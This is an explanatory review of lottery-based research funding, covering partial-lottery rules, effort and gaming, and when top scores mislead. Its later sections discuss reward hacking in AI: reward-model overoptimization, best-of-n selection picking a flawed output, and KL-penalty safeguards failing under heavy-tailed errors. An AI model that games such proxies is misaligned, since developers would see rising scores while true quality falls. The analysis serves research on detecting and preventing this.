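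MERIT also ignores the best estimates of proposals' quality, which many funders would want to use. Suppose two proposals compete for one grant. The first has a range of 0 to 1 and a best estimate of 0.5, and the second has a range of 0.1 to 0.2 and a best estimate of 0.15. Because the ranges overlap, MERIT tosses a coin, while the Swiss rule funds the first proposal outright. If the estimates are at all trustworthy, the coin toss gives up a lot of expected quality in exchange for MERIT's guarantee.

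### One vote can still change the odds sharply

Funders often adopt lotteries so that tiny differences in score will not decide who gets a grant, but a lottery with a sharp boundary can have the same problem at that boundary. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) tested the Swiss rule and their own MERIT on the data from the foundation and the conferences. They found that changing one review by one point could change an applicant's probability of selection by more than 0.3.

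Funding more grants can also lower an applicant's chances. In the Swiss data, increasing the number of grants from 89 to 90 reduced some proposals' chances from 75% to 52% under the Swiss rule. An extra grant moves the funding line, and the new line may run through a larger group of similar proposals. MERIT also has this defect, and Goldberg and colleagues prove that no rule can always avoid it while giving the best worst-case guarantee.

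Their later proposal, the Clipped Linear Lottery, removes both problems by letting the odds rise gradually:

pᵢ = w × scoreᵢ + b, with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1

The slope w determines how quickly the odds rise with the score, and b is a constant, the same for every proposal, that makes the odds add up to the number of grants. Suppose four proposals compete for two grants, with w = 2 and b = −0.6. A score of 0.4 gives a 20% chance and a score of 0.7 gives an 80% chance. A proposal that scores 0.3 or less has no chance, and one that scores 0.8 or more is certain to get a grant.

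The slope also sets the width of the pool. A gentle slope brings more proposals into the draw and limits the influence of any one review, but it gives up more of the top scores. Goldberg and colleagues prove that if the score is the average of r reviews on a scale from 0 to 1, the total score lost compared with funding the top k of n proposals is at most

k(1 − k/n) / (2Lr)

L is the limit on instability. If one review changes by some amount, the changes in everyone's odds add up to at most L times that amount.

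With 100 proposals, ten grants, five reviews per proposal and L = 1, changing one review by a tenth of the scale moves the odds by at most 0.1 in total. Proposals whose scores fall within a band covering 0.4 of the scale enter the draw. The ten winners' scores add up to at most 0.9 less than those of the top ten, or 0.09 per grant, whereas an even draw among all 100 could lose as much as 9. No rule with the same stability can guarantee a loss below 0.81, so the Clipped Linear Lottery is close to the best available. These losses are in the proxy, and the loss in true value will be smaller if the scores are noisy.

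Gradual odds can conflict with the rule that a clearly weaker proposal never wins ahead of a clearly stronger one. If every range is very narrow and none overlap, that rule forces the funder to follow the ranking exactly. If there is money for ten proposals, a tiny change that swaps the tenth and eleventh then moves one from certain funding to certain rejection. Goldberg and colleagues recommend MERIT for funders that distrust the numerical scale, and the Clipped Linear Lottery for those mainly concerned about the influence of a single review.

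### Softmax odds come from a penalty on concentration

Another way to let the odds rise with the score is to treat an even draw as the default and charge a price for departing from it. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados (2026), in *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty*, take this approach for a funder that scores researchers on their past publications. Their funder chooses the odds that maximize

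(1 − α) Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ − ατ KL(p‖u)

Here sᵢ is researcher i's score, and KL(p‖u) is the KL divergence of the odds p from an even draw u. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much spreading the chances matters, and τ scales the penalty. Dividing by 1 − α combines α and τ into one coefficient, λ = ατ/(1 − α).

At the best odds, moving a sliver of probability from researcher j to researcher i must bring no net gain. The move raises the expected score by sᵢ − sⱼ per unit of probability, and raises the penalty by λ(ln pᵢ − ln pⱼ). Setting these equal gives

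pᵢ/pⱼ = exp((sᵢ − sⱼ)/λ)

These are softmax odds, the same as in soft best-of-n, where λ is called the temperature.

The choice of penalty determines the form of the odds. Replacing the KL divergence with a penalty on the sum of the squared odds gives the Clipped Linear Lottery instead of softmax. The linear rule gives the weakest options zero odds, so it doesn't need the separate minimum standard that softmax needs to exclude them. In experiments by Goldberg and colleagues, the linear rule also lost less of the top scores than softmax did for the same stability.

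### Fitting the rule to impact removes the lottery

The derivation converts a penalty into a set of odds, but it doesn't determine how large the penalty should be. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados tried to estimate that from data on about 4,400 researchers at 20 institutions. They scored each researcher on one five-year period by averaging percentile ranks for number of publications, citations per publication and citations to the most-cited publication. They then looked for the settings that would have directed money to the researchers with the best results in the next five years.

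The best setting for α was zero, which removes the penalty and therefore the randomness. The fitted lottery selected only five researchers. A version without a lottery also gave the highest scorers as much money as the tested settings allowed.

Sorzano and Pueche-Granados attribute this concentration to the partial predictability of research and to its heavy-tailed returns, where a few projects account for much of the total impact. Heavy tails are a doubtful explanation, because percentile ranks compress the extremes. The most-cited researcher at an institution gets almost the same rank as the next one, even with ten times as many citations. A simpler explanation is that the objective was the sum of each researcher's share of the money multiplied by their later score. Under that objective, any useful prediction favors giving all the money to the people with the best predicted scores.

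Under the objective, a researcher's millionth franc also buys as much as the first. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados cite evidence that extra funding brings diminishing returns beyond some point, and dividing a national budget among five people would surely pass it, so their calculation doesn't justify funding only five people. Including diminishing returns would spread the money more widely, but it still wouldn't justify a lottery, because a funder could divide the money among a fixed list of researchers.

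Sorzano and Pueche-Granados conclude that the objective has to include exploration and diversity as explicit policy aims. A funder therefore has to decide how much expected score to give up for them before it sets α, because α = 0 will always look best on impact data alone.

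## Does a lottery reduce gaming and wasted effort?

In theory, a lottery reduces wasted effort, because applicants gain nothing by improving a proposal that already meets the standard. But most applicants to New Zealand's lottery said they spent as much time on their proposals as they would have without it. A lottery can also make gaming worse if weak applicants can easily fake meeting the standard.

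### Why applicants keep polishing

Under a strict ranking, nobody knows where the funding line will fall, so any small improvement might decide whether a proposal is funded. Suppose the line would fall at 8.0 if everyone sent in a first draft. An applicant with a 7.9 has good reason to spend another week on the proposal. If everyone does the same, the line rises to 8.5 and the same people win.

Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021), in *Strategic ranking*, prove a result of this kind for a model of school admissions. Applicants who start with more skill also finish ahead, so their effort raises scores without changing who gets in. Adding randomness reduces the pressure on applicants, but the school then admits people with lower scores. When one group of applicants has fewer resources, randomness can also narrow the welfare gap between groups.

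If a funder draws at random, with equal odds, from proposals that score 7 or more, an applicant gains nothing by raising a score from 7.5 to 8.5. Someone with a 6.8 still has a strong reason to improve, and someone who can't predict the reviewers' scores may aim well above 7 to be safe. But passing brings only a chance of a grant, so it is worth less effort than a guaranteed grant would be.

### Who applies, and how much they spend

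Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, turn this reasoning into a model. Each researcher has a project of value v and chooses how strong a proposal to write. A proposal of strength x costs c(v, x), measured in the research the applicant gives up to write it. Strong proposals cost less to write when the underlying idea is good, which is why proposals tell the funder anything at all. The researcher chooses x to maximize

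(v + v₀) × η(x) − (1 − k) × c(v, x)

Here η(x) is the chance of winning, v₀ is the private benefit of a grant, such as prestige or promotion, and k is the share of the writing effort that benefits the researcher by sharpening the idea; the rest is wasted.

If reviewers judge proposals perfectly, everyone with a project above a certain value applies, and all their proposals are equally strong. The proposals have to be just strong enough to deter the next researcher in line, who gives up only when the wasted effort would equal the whole reward. With few grants, that researcher's project is also valuable, so the required effort is very high. As the number of grants falls toward one, the effort wasted on the last grant approaches the value of the project it funds.

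In a lottery where a fraction q of researchers qualify and a fraction p win, qualifying is worth only p/q as much as a guaranteed grant, so applicants reduce their effort in the same proportion. This leads to Gross and Bergstrom's main result that the net gain per grant depends on how many people qualify for the draw, not on how many of them win.

The table uses their example values and assumes that review is perfect and that the funder can support 15% of researchers. Project values range from 0.25 to 1, and low values are the most common.

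| Rule | Average value per grant | Waste per grant | Net gain | Net gain if v₀ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the best 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| Draw from the best 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

The lottery funds weaker projects, but the reduction in effort outweighs the lost value. Three times as many people apply, and each puts in much less effort. The applicant with the least valuable project wastes 0.17 under the lottery, compared with 0.71 under the ranking. When prestige adds to the reward, applicants work harder for the same grants, and the ranking leaves science worse off than if the funder had made no grants.

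Gross and Bergstrom did not base their values on data, so the direction of the result matters more than its size. Real reviewers also make errors, which already discourage the strongest applicants from excessive polishing, so a lottery would save less than the table suggests. A tiered draw that gives better proposals better odds falls between the ranking and the even draw in both value and waste.

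The saving also depends on how many extra people apply. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), in *Designing Scientific Grants*, a survey of the economics of grants, explain that noisier selection attracts weaker applicants because success depends less on merit. According to Davies and Ingram, applications to the British Academy's small grants rose by 32% after it introduced its lottery. With that increase, total writing time falls only if each applicant spends at least 24% less time writing.

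### Is the effort really wasted?

Myers (2024) replies in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* that writing a proposal may itself be useful scientific work. He cites a survey in which scientists said about 38% of the time they spent preparing proposals contributed directly to their scholarship.

Gross and Bergstrom allow for some of this by assuming that applicants recover a third of their costs. Changing that share doesn't affect the net gain in their model, because when writing is more useful to applicants, they do more of it until the waste is as large as before. The result changes only if writing benefits other people, since applicants ignore those benefits when deciding how long to spend. Myers argues that such benefits could be large, because scientists capture very little of the value they create. In the example with no private reward, the ranking would do as well as the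 lottery if each hour of writing gave other people benefits worth about 28% of its cost.

Myers also analyzed a survey of 2,640 professors at major US universities, who expected to spend about seven hours a week raising funds. Those who planned to spend more time on fundraising did not expect to do significantly less research, after adjustments for expected funding and other differences. This is weak evidence that fundraising is harmless, because only about 3% of the professors invited completed the survey, their answers were forecasts, and someone with an exciting idea may plan to do both more fundraising and more research.

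Augias and Perez-Richet (2023) make a stronger case against lotteries, and Carnehl and colleagues apply it to grants. In the model, applicants can put in effort that actually improves their projects, and the funder wants only exceptional ones. The best rule is then a fixed cutoff, set above the quality that would satisfy the funder. Applicants just below the cutoff work hard to reach it. Random approval near the cutoff would motivate some other applicants, including strong ones who want to avoid the draw. But it would also reject good projects and discourage applicants who would otherwise have worked to reach the cutoff.

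The answer changes when effort only makes a proposal look better. Carnehl and colleagues describe a model by Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) in which the best rule can include a lottery, depending on how hard it is to exaggerate. The lottery helps because it lowers the reward for reaching a very high score. Real proposals involve both this kind of effort and effort that improves the research, so the case for a lottery is stronger where reviewers reward presentation than where they push applicants to run a pilot study or fix a flawed design.

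### Most applicants say they worked just as hard

Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed applicants for New Zealand's Explorer Grants, which the Health Research Council awards by lottery among proposals that pass a review. Of the 325 people they invited, 126 (39%) replied.

| Effect of knowing about the draw | Share of respondents |
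|---|---|
| Spent the same amount of time | 75% |
| Spent less time | 16% |
| Spent more time | 5% |
| Unsure about time spent | 5% |
| Did not change their approach to the application | 69% |
| Changed their approach | 25% |

The median applicant reported spending ten days on a six-page proposal. Liu and colleagues were surprised that so few applicants had reduced the time they spent, and suggest this was because applicants still had to convince a panel before entering the draw.

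The council's figures support that explanation. From 2013 to 2019 it received 394 applications. Only 86 passed the panel, and 56 of those won a grant. Getting through the review was therefore the hard part, since an applicant who passed had a 65% chance of winning. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, that chance would reduce the reward for passing by only about a third. The survey shows that this lottery saved little time, but one that admitted most applicants and funded one in ten of them could have a larger effect.

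The answers are also rough because applicants had to guess how long they would have spent under different rules. Past winners were much more likely to reply than applicants the panel had turned down (61% versus 24%).

Simpler forms do not necessarily save time either. Gross and Bergstrom report that when Australia's main medical research funder halved the length of its applications in 2014, researchers spent more time on them. Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation replaced two competitions a year with a single two-stage one, partly to reduce applicants' work, but the total work barely fell. Gross and Bergstrom take both cases as signs that effort depends on the value and number of grants rather than on the application format.

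Reviewers may not save time either. Davies and Ingram studied a small scheme at the University of Leeds in which reviewers gave only yes-or-no answers and a draw settled the middle cases. Four of the seven reviewers who responded said they spent as much time as usual, and the other three were unsure. The scheme did need fewer reviewers, 14 instead of 20, so its total burden may still have fallen.

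### Drawing before anyone reviews

Roumbanis (2023), in *New Arguments for a Pure Lottery in Research Funding*, argues that a partial lottery cannot solve the problem, because researchers still have to write proposals and their colleagues still have to read them. He would abolish proposals. In his sketch for Sweden, universities would receive 60% to 70% of government research money directly, and a lottery would distribute the rest, mainly to less established researchers. A computer would check only that applicants meet formal requirements, such as having a PhD.

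Gross and Bergstrom's example values happen to favor this plan. A draw among all researchers, with no proposals, would fund projects worth 0.50 on average and waste nothing, compared with 0.28 from the screened lottery. But the example assumes that even the worst project is worth a quarter of the best one. If more than about 44% of the people in an open draw had worthless projects, the screened lottery would do better. Roumbanis relies on universities to keep such people out when they hire, so some of the competition and waste would probably move to hiring.

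A German foundation has tried a less radical version, in which it draws lots before any quality screen and reviews proposals afterwards. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) studies this scheme, Freiraum, which funds new approaches to university teaching. In 2024 the foundation received 6,033 short statements of up to 1,500 characters, of which 5,792 were eligible. It drew 500 of the eligible statements at random and invited those applicants to submit full proposals. It received 461 proposals and funded 152 after peer review.

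Luebber and colleagues estimate that the whole process cost €4.19 million in working time and other expenses. If everyone willing to write a full proposal had done so, the cost would have been €13.13 million, so holding the draw first was 68% cheaper. The saving of about €9 million is 18% of the money the scheme had available to award.

The higher figure comes from a simulation based on applicants' own estimates of how likely they were to submit without a draw, and on the hours reported by 81 or fewer people who had already won the draw. Those people had about a 30% chance of a grant. In an ordinary competition the chance would have been about 4%, and applicants might have spent less time applying at those odds, which would make the true saving smaller.

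Applicants reported spending about six hours on each short statement, and their collaborators nearly five more, although the quality of the text had no effect on the draw. At the €40 an hour that Luebber and colleagues assume, this time comes to about €2.6 million, or roughly 60% of the scheme's total cost. Some of it went into developing the idea, which applicants would need if they won, but the hours still suggest that people do not cut their effort as sharply as the contest model predicts.

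Drawing first also means that reviewers never see most of the good ideas. The simulation implies that an ordinary competition for 150 grants would attract about 4,150 full proposals. If scores follow a bell curve, the best 150 of 4,150 average 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the best 150 of a random 500 average 1.2. Drawing first therefore lowers the average true value of the funded projects by about 0.2 standard deviations if scores have a correlation of 0.2 with true value, and by about 0.5 if the correlation is 0.5. Reviewers said the proposals were about as good as they had expected, but the reviewers had no comparison group, and Luebber and colleagues could not assess the proposals themselves.

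Women made up 40.8% of applicants in 2022, before the foundation introduced the draw, and about 45% in the next two years. Their share of awards rose from 38.0% in 2022 to 46.6% in 2023 and 47.4% in 2024. The increase in their share of awards was barely statistically significant in one-sided tests, which checked only for a rise. The 2022 round was unusual because the foundation accepted proposals in order of arrival until it had 600, which may have favored people who could drop other work and write quickly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a draw differs from ordinary peer review.

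### Using chance against people who game the rules

In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) study a selector who wants to accept qualified people when anyone can spend resources to inflate their score. In one of their examples, scores run from 1 to 100, and people are qualified if their true score is at least 50. Inflating a score by one point takes resources worth a third of the value of acceptance.

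With a cutoff of 50, people at 48 and 49 will put in effort to reach it. The selector can keep them out by raising the cutoff to 52, but then the qualified people at 50 and 51 have to put in effort to get in. If there is one person at each score, the combined effort of those two qualified people equals the value of one acceptance.

Suppose the selector instead accepts people at 49 a third of the time, people at 50 two-thirds of the time, and everyone from 51 up. Each extra point between 48 and 51 now adds one-third to the chance of acceptance, which only offsets the effort of faking that point, so nobody gains by cheating. The selector makes two-thirds of a mistake on average, but nobody wastes effort. If a mistake is as bad as wasting effort worth one acceptance, the random rule is better. Braverman and Garg prove that, under fairly general assumptions about the effort needed to inflate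 a score, the most efficient random rule gives people no reason to do so.

An even draw is a cruder version of this rule. The chance of selection still jumps at the standard, but from zero to, say, one in three instead of to certainty. The Clipped Linear Lottery comes closer to what Braverman and Garg recommend, because its odds rise gradually with the score.

The selector has to keep its promise to use the lottery, which is difficult because once everyone reports honestly, it could make better decisions by accepting exactly those at 50 or above. If applicants expect it to do this, they will start inflating their scores again. A funder that publishes its rules and holds a supervised draw can commit itself more easily than an employer that decides in private. Braverman and Garg suggest that limiting the information selectors receive may be more practical than asking them to ignore what they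 know.

Chance can also enter through the criteria. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study pay schemes that leave workers unsure which task will earn more. They quote Bevan and Hood (2004), who wanted assessment of English hospitals to be less predictable and compared it to an exam with unseen questions, where students are safest studying the whole syllabus. Suppose a worker has ten hours to divide between two tasks. One pays €8 an hour and the other €2, but a coin toss decides which is which, and the worker doesn't know the result in advance. Spending all ten hours on one task earns either €80 or €20, while splitting them evenly earns €50 for certain. A worker who dislikes risk will split the time fairly evenly, even if one task is a little easier.

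This works less well if the worker doesn't mind risk, and the employer may have to pay more to compensate for any remaining uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues also find that open rules are better when the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier, or has little need for both tasks. An ordinary grant lottery doesn't have this effect, because applicants know exactly which criteria they have to meet. A funder could come closer to the effect by checking a randomly chosen part of each proposal in depth.

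### The standard has to be hard to fake

In a draw, a proposal that barely passes by trickery has the same chance as an excellent one. Suppose a funder has ten grants and receives 30 sound proposals that meet its standard, at least ten of them comfortably. Applicants with 60 weak proposals also try to game the selection. The table shows how many sound proposals win.

| What the gaming achieves | Ranking | Even draw |
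|---|---|---|
| All 60 just reach the standard | 10 | 3.3 |
| All 60 reach the top of the ranking | 0 | 3.3 |
| All 60 would reach the top, but a check removes 50 of them | 0 | 7.5 |

Replacing a ranking with a draw makes the first case much worse. AI writing tools may be making that case more common, since they help weak applicants produce a passable proposal. The draw does better than a ranking in the other two cases, and its advantage is by far the largest when the standard includes a check that is hard to pass dishonestly.

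Randomizing helps against gaming only if gamed proposals make up a smaller share of the lottery pool than of the top ranks, which usually requires a standard that is harder to fake than a high rank. Lowering the cutoff on the same score makes passing easier to fake, so a funder should instead base the standard on things it can verify, such as whether preliminary data exist. The same concern applies to AI systems trained to meet a standard, because training can reward any trick that passes it.

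A funder can keep the burden of checking low by checking selectively. Carnehl and colleagues describe a design by Ben-Porath and colleagues (2014) in which applicants for a single grant state their own merit. If anyone claims to be above a set level, the funder investigates the highest claim and awards the grant if it is true. If nobody does, the funder draws lots. Applicants have no reason to exaggerate, because the funder would catch any false claim that would otherwise win. The design requires an investigation that reliably reveals the truth, which is hard to arrange for research that nobody has done yet.

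A funder that can judge merit only after awarding a grant can use a lottery to encourage honesty. In a model by Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), which Carnehl and colleagues also discuss, applicants who say they are strong all enter the draw, and those who admit to being weaker enter with a lower probability. The funder later penalizes any winner who lied. If the penalty removes 60% of the grant's value, weaker applicants will tell the truth as long as doing so gives them at least 40% of a strong applicant's chance of winning. The funder gives some grants to weaker applicants in return for honest information about the rest.

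To prevent duplicate entries, Freiraum excluded identical or very similar statements from the same working group. At Leeds, one applicant thought the yes-or-no criteria were quite easy to meet. One reviewer noticed that each additional proposal in the draw reduced the chances of the others. Another, when unsure how to vote, hoped the draw would still give some proposals a chance. If reviewers act on such thoughts, the standard for entering the draw will shift with how many proposals they think deserve a chance.

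## When is the highest-scoring option worse than a merely good one?

The highest-scoring option is worse than a merely good one when expected true value rises with the score up to a point and then falls. This can happen because people fake high scores. It can also happen without cheating, if the highest scores come mostly from unreliable measurements, if the score is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount, or if a few rare options score highly because of a flaw in how the score is calculated.

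### The downturn condition

Let V be an option's true value and S its score. The selector needs to know the shape of

m(s) = E[V | S = s]

which is the average true value of all options that score s. If true value and noise both follow bell curves, m(s) never stops rising. There is a downturn if m is lower at some high score than at a more modest one.

A downturn doesn't automatically justify a lottery. An even draw among k options has an expected true value equal to the average of their m values, so it beats the top-score rule only if

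(1/k) Σᵢ m(sᵢ) > m(highest score)

Suppose four options, ordered from lowest to highest score, have expected true values of 2, 4, 6 and 5. The highest-scoring option is worse than the second-highest, but choosing uniformly at random among all four gives an expected value of only 4.25. Choosing uniformly between the two highest-scoring options gives 5.5, which is better than the 5 from taking the highest-scoring one.

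### Extreme scores can reveal an unreliable source

In *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, Denrell and Liu (2012) simulated a game in which success in one round made success in the next more likely. According to a summary by the health site The Doctor Will See You Now, five million players each played 50 rounds. Each player had a skill level and a dependency, which set how strongly one round's result affected the next. Players just below the top were often more skilled than those at the top.

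A simplified version shows why. Suppose half the players are skilled and win a round with probability 0.6, while the others win with probability 0.4. In each group, half the players have independent rounds, and the other half repeat their first result in every later round. A skilled player with independent rounds would win all 50 rounds less than once in 100 billion games, so anyone with 50 wins is almost certainly a repeater who won the first round. Such a player has only a 60% chance of being skilled, because the later wins add no evidence. A player with 35 wins must have had independent rounds, and has a more than 99.9% chance of being skilled.

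Scores from reviewers or reward models can behave the same way if some are much less reliable than others and the selector can't tell which. Suppose true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error in the score has a standard deviation of 0.5 for nine-tenths of the options and 3 for the other tenth.

| Score | Chance that the score is an unreliable one | Expected true value |
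|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 14% | 1.41 |
| 2.5 | 26% | 1.55 |
| 3 | 48% | 1.40 |
| 4 | 91% | 0.64 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.51 |

Reliable sources so rarely produce a score of 5 that a 5 almost certainly comes from an unreliable source, so it is weak evidence of true value. Above 5, expected true value slowly rises again, but a score would have to exceed 15 for expected true value to be as high as it is at 2.5.

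With 100 such options, the top scorer has an expected true value of about 0.8, while an equal-chance lottery among the top 20 gives about 1.1, even though all the errors are unbiased and unrelated to true value. But someone who knew the figures in the table could pick the option with a score nearest 2.5 and get about 1.5. They could also shrink each score by the right amount if they knew which scores were unreliable. The lottery is a substitute for information about reliability, so a funder should first check whether it already has that information, for instance from the number of reviewers per proposal or how much they disagree.

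### Errors that are occasionally enormous

A downturn can also occur when every score is equally reliable. *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) models firms whose performance is the sum of skill, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and luck, which is drawn once and never changes. The table applies this model to firms that pass a performance cutoff, and compares luck that follows a bell curve with luck that follows a Cauchy distribution, which looks similar in the middle but produces extreme values far more often.

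| Cutoff | Share of passing firms with high skill, bell-curve luck | Share with high skill, Cauchy luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 2 | 87% | 63% |
| 5 | 99% | 55% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 53% |

To pass a cutoff of 10, a skilled firm needs luck of at least 9 and an unskilled one needs luck of at least 10. If luck follows a bell curve, luck of at least 10 is thousands of times less likely than luck of at least 9. If it follows a Cauchy distribution, the two are almost equally likely, so passing is almost no evidence of skill. Denrell and colleagues prove that the share of skilled firms returns to 50% at very high cutoffs if and only if luck is "long-tailed" in this sense.

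Each percentage is also the chance of picking a skilled firm in a random draw that gives every passing firm an equal chance. With 100 firms, a cutoff of 1, and Cauchy-distributed luck, the draw picks a skilled firm 67% of the time, while the top performer is skilled only about 52% of the time. If luck instead follows a bell curve, the draw picks a skilled firm 76% of the time, and the top performer is skilled more than 90% of the time. Whether the draw is better than choosing the top performer therefore depends on the shape of the luck distribution.

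Denrell and colleagues also found a remedy that needs no lottery, which is to test firms repeatedly. If luck is redrawn for every test, the share of skilled firms among the survivors always rises with more tests, whatever the distribution of luck. At a cutoff of 1 with Cauchy luck, a skilled firm passes half the time and an unskilled one a quarter of the time, so each test passed doubles the odds that a firm is skilled. A firm that passes three has an 89% chance of being skilled. A funder could get a fresh test from new reviewers who don't share the first group's mistakes. Running the same reward model again on the same answer would repeat its error.

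### The catastrophic Goodhart theorem

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general version for learned scores. They write the proxy as X + V, where X is the error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose X and V are independent, X is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense), and V has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail. Then

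E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

As the cutoff t rises, the options that pass become no better on average than options picked without any selection, because a huge total is much more likely to come from one huge error than from a large error and a large true value together. Error makes up nearly all of the total, and true value keeps its ordinary distribution among the options that pass.

Kwa and colleagues note that this could describe a satisficing agent that chooses at random among acceptable actions, so the theorem is also a reason for caution about random choice when the standard for "acceptable" is very high.

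If the error X is light-tailed enough, as a bell curve is, and the true value V is independent of X and has no upper limit, then expected true value instead grows without limit as the cutoff rises.

Heavy tails also undermine the common safeguard of penalizing a model's KL divergence from the original model while training it for higher scores. The penalty is meant to keep the model's behavior in the range where the score is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, a model can reach any average score with almost no divergence. Suppose the original model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³. Raising the chance of a score above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand adds about 15 points to the average score. The divergence is only about 0.02, compared with up to 3.6 for best-of-100. If error accounts for those huge scores, the average true value barely changes,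 because 999 in 1,000 outputs are the same as before.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem describes what happens at extreme cutoffs, not where the downturn begins. It also requires true value to have the lighter tail. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), when both tails are heavy the result depends on which is heavier, and when only true value is heavy-tailed the problem disappears. Research may be closer to that last case, because a few projects account for much of its impact and reviewers' marks have a fixed maximum.

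"Catastrophic" also overstates the harm when errors are independent of true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which overoptimizing is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. With independent errors, a better option is always at least as likely to pass a cutoff as a worse one, so the options that pass are on average at least as good as the base distribution. Selecting above a cutoff can therefore be useless, but it can do worse than no selection only if the errors are related to true value.

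Such a relation can also cause a downturn when errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value follows a standard bell curve. The score is exact for options with a true value below −1 or above 1, and the rest have bell-curve errors with a variance of 4. The average true value of options that pass the cutoff is about 0.74 at a cutoff of 1 but only about 0.32 at a cutoff of 4, because mediocre options with lucky scores far outnumber excellent ones. As the cutoff rises further, the average climbs back toward 1, rather than going to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because the best of the mediocre options need the smallest errors to pass. Their main point still holds, since true value doesn't grow without limit.

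Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 answers from a chat model roughly followed a bell curve, as did the smaller reward model's scores for random strings of text. The larger reward model's scores for random strings were harder to classify. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found a string that scored about 1.9 points above the chat model's average. Producing that string 1% of the time would raise the average score by only 0.02 points, but it would mean a divergence of about 13 from the chat model, which was very unlikely to write it.

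This is fairly good evidence against heavy tails in those two models, though a stronger search might find higher scores. It is not evidence against a downturn. Other researchers have measured downturns with learned reward models, and Kwa and colleagues think these probably occur because the errors depend on true value.

### Rare options that exploit a flaw

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example of such dependence. A language model can produce three outputs. The proxy is 60% true value and 40% a spurious feature that raters happened to reward in the training data.

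| Output | Base odds | True value | Spurious feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Output C has the highest proxy score but is the worst output. The proxy correctly ranks A above B, and these two make up 98% of what the model writes. Across the base distribution, the proxy's correlation with true value is 0.88, far higher than the 0.24 correlation between two reviewers of the same UK grant proposal.

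Best-of-n returns C if any of the n outputs is C, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It returns B only if all n outputs are B. Otherwise it returns A.

| Rule | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.613 | 0.84 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.624 | 0.81 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Always the highest possible score | 0.640 | 0.40 |
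| Even draw from the top half | 0.621 | 0.88 |
| Even draw from the top 10% | 0.624 | 0.80 |
| Even draw from the top 2% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of a few candidates helps, because they usually include an A. By n = 10, true value is past its peak but still higher than with no selection. From n = 19 onward, selecting is worse than taking the model's first output. The average proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would see steady improvement.

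The draw from the top half does best because 48 of every 50 outputs in that half are A. When the draw is from the top 2%, the pool contains only C, so randomizing has no effect. A fixed score threshold gives the same pattern. An even draw among outputs that score at least 0.6 is worth 0.88, and one among those that score at least 0.63 is worth 0.4. The example therefore supports a moderately selective draw, but it doesn't show how to choose the fraction when the developer doesn't know how common C is. A developer who knew about C could reject it and always return A, which is worth 0.9.

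Training can produce the same downturn. Gans considers a model trained to multiply each output's base odds by exp(score/λ), where a smaller λ means stronger optimization. Average true value falls from about 0.85 at λ = 0.02 to about 0.55 at λ = 0.005, and as λ approaches zero the model writes only C.

### Finding a downturn without seeing true value

A selector can't calculate m(s) from scores alone. As the three-output example shows, even a high overall correlation (0.88 in that case) is weak reassurance, because it mostly reflects common options. The distribution of scores can reveal a heavy tail, but not a flaw like C's, whose score is only 0.02 above A's. Finding that the top scorers are worse than their scores predicted doesn't help either, because ordinary noise has the same effect.

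Direct evidence requires a more careful judgment of true value, such as expert checks that are too expensive to run on every option. The results depend heavily on which options are checked. If a developer checked 100 random outputs in the three-output example, about two would be C, and there is a 13% chance that none would be. If the developer instead ran best-of-100 100 separate times and checked the winners, about 87 would be C.

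The most informative test is to measure the winners' average true value at several strengths of selection and see whether it falls. Suppose the judged values of individual winners have a standard deviation of 0.3. About ten winners each from best-of-4 and best-of-100 would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 0.84 to 0.47. Detecting the earlier drop from 0.84 to 0.81 would take more than 1,000 winners at each setting. A small test can therefore detect a severe decline but will probably miss its beginning, which is a reason to stop well short of the strongest selection that has passed such a test.

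The careful judges must not share the proxy's errors. If they also like the spurious feature that raises C's score, they may rate C highly and report no downturn. Judges with different training or better tools come closer to the fresh test in Denrell and colleagues' model, as does checking whether the answer works.

The best repair for a downturn depends on its cause. Capping the score prevents heavy-tailed errors, but Kwa and colleagues point out that it also hides real differences when true value is heavy-tailed, as with a stock trader's profits. A cap would not fix the three-output example, where all the scores already lie between 0.48 and 0.64.

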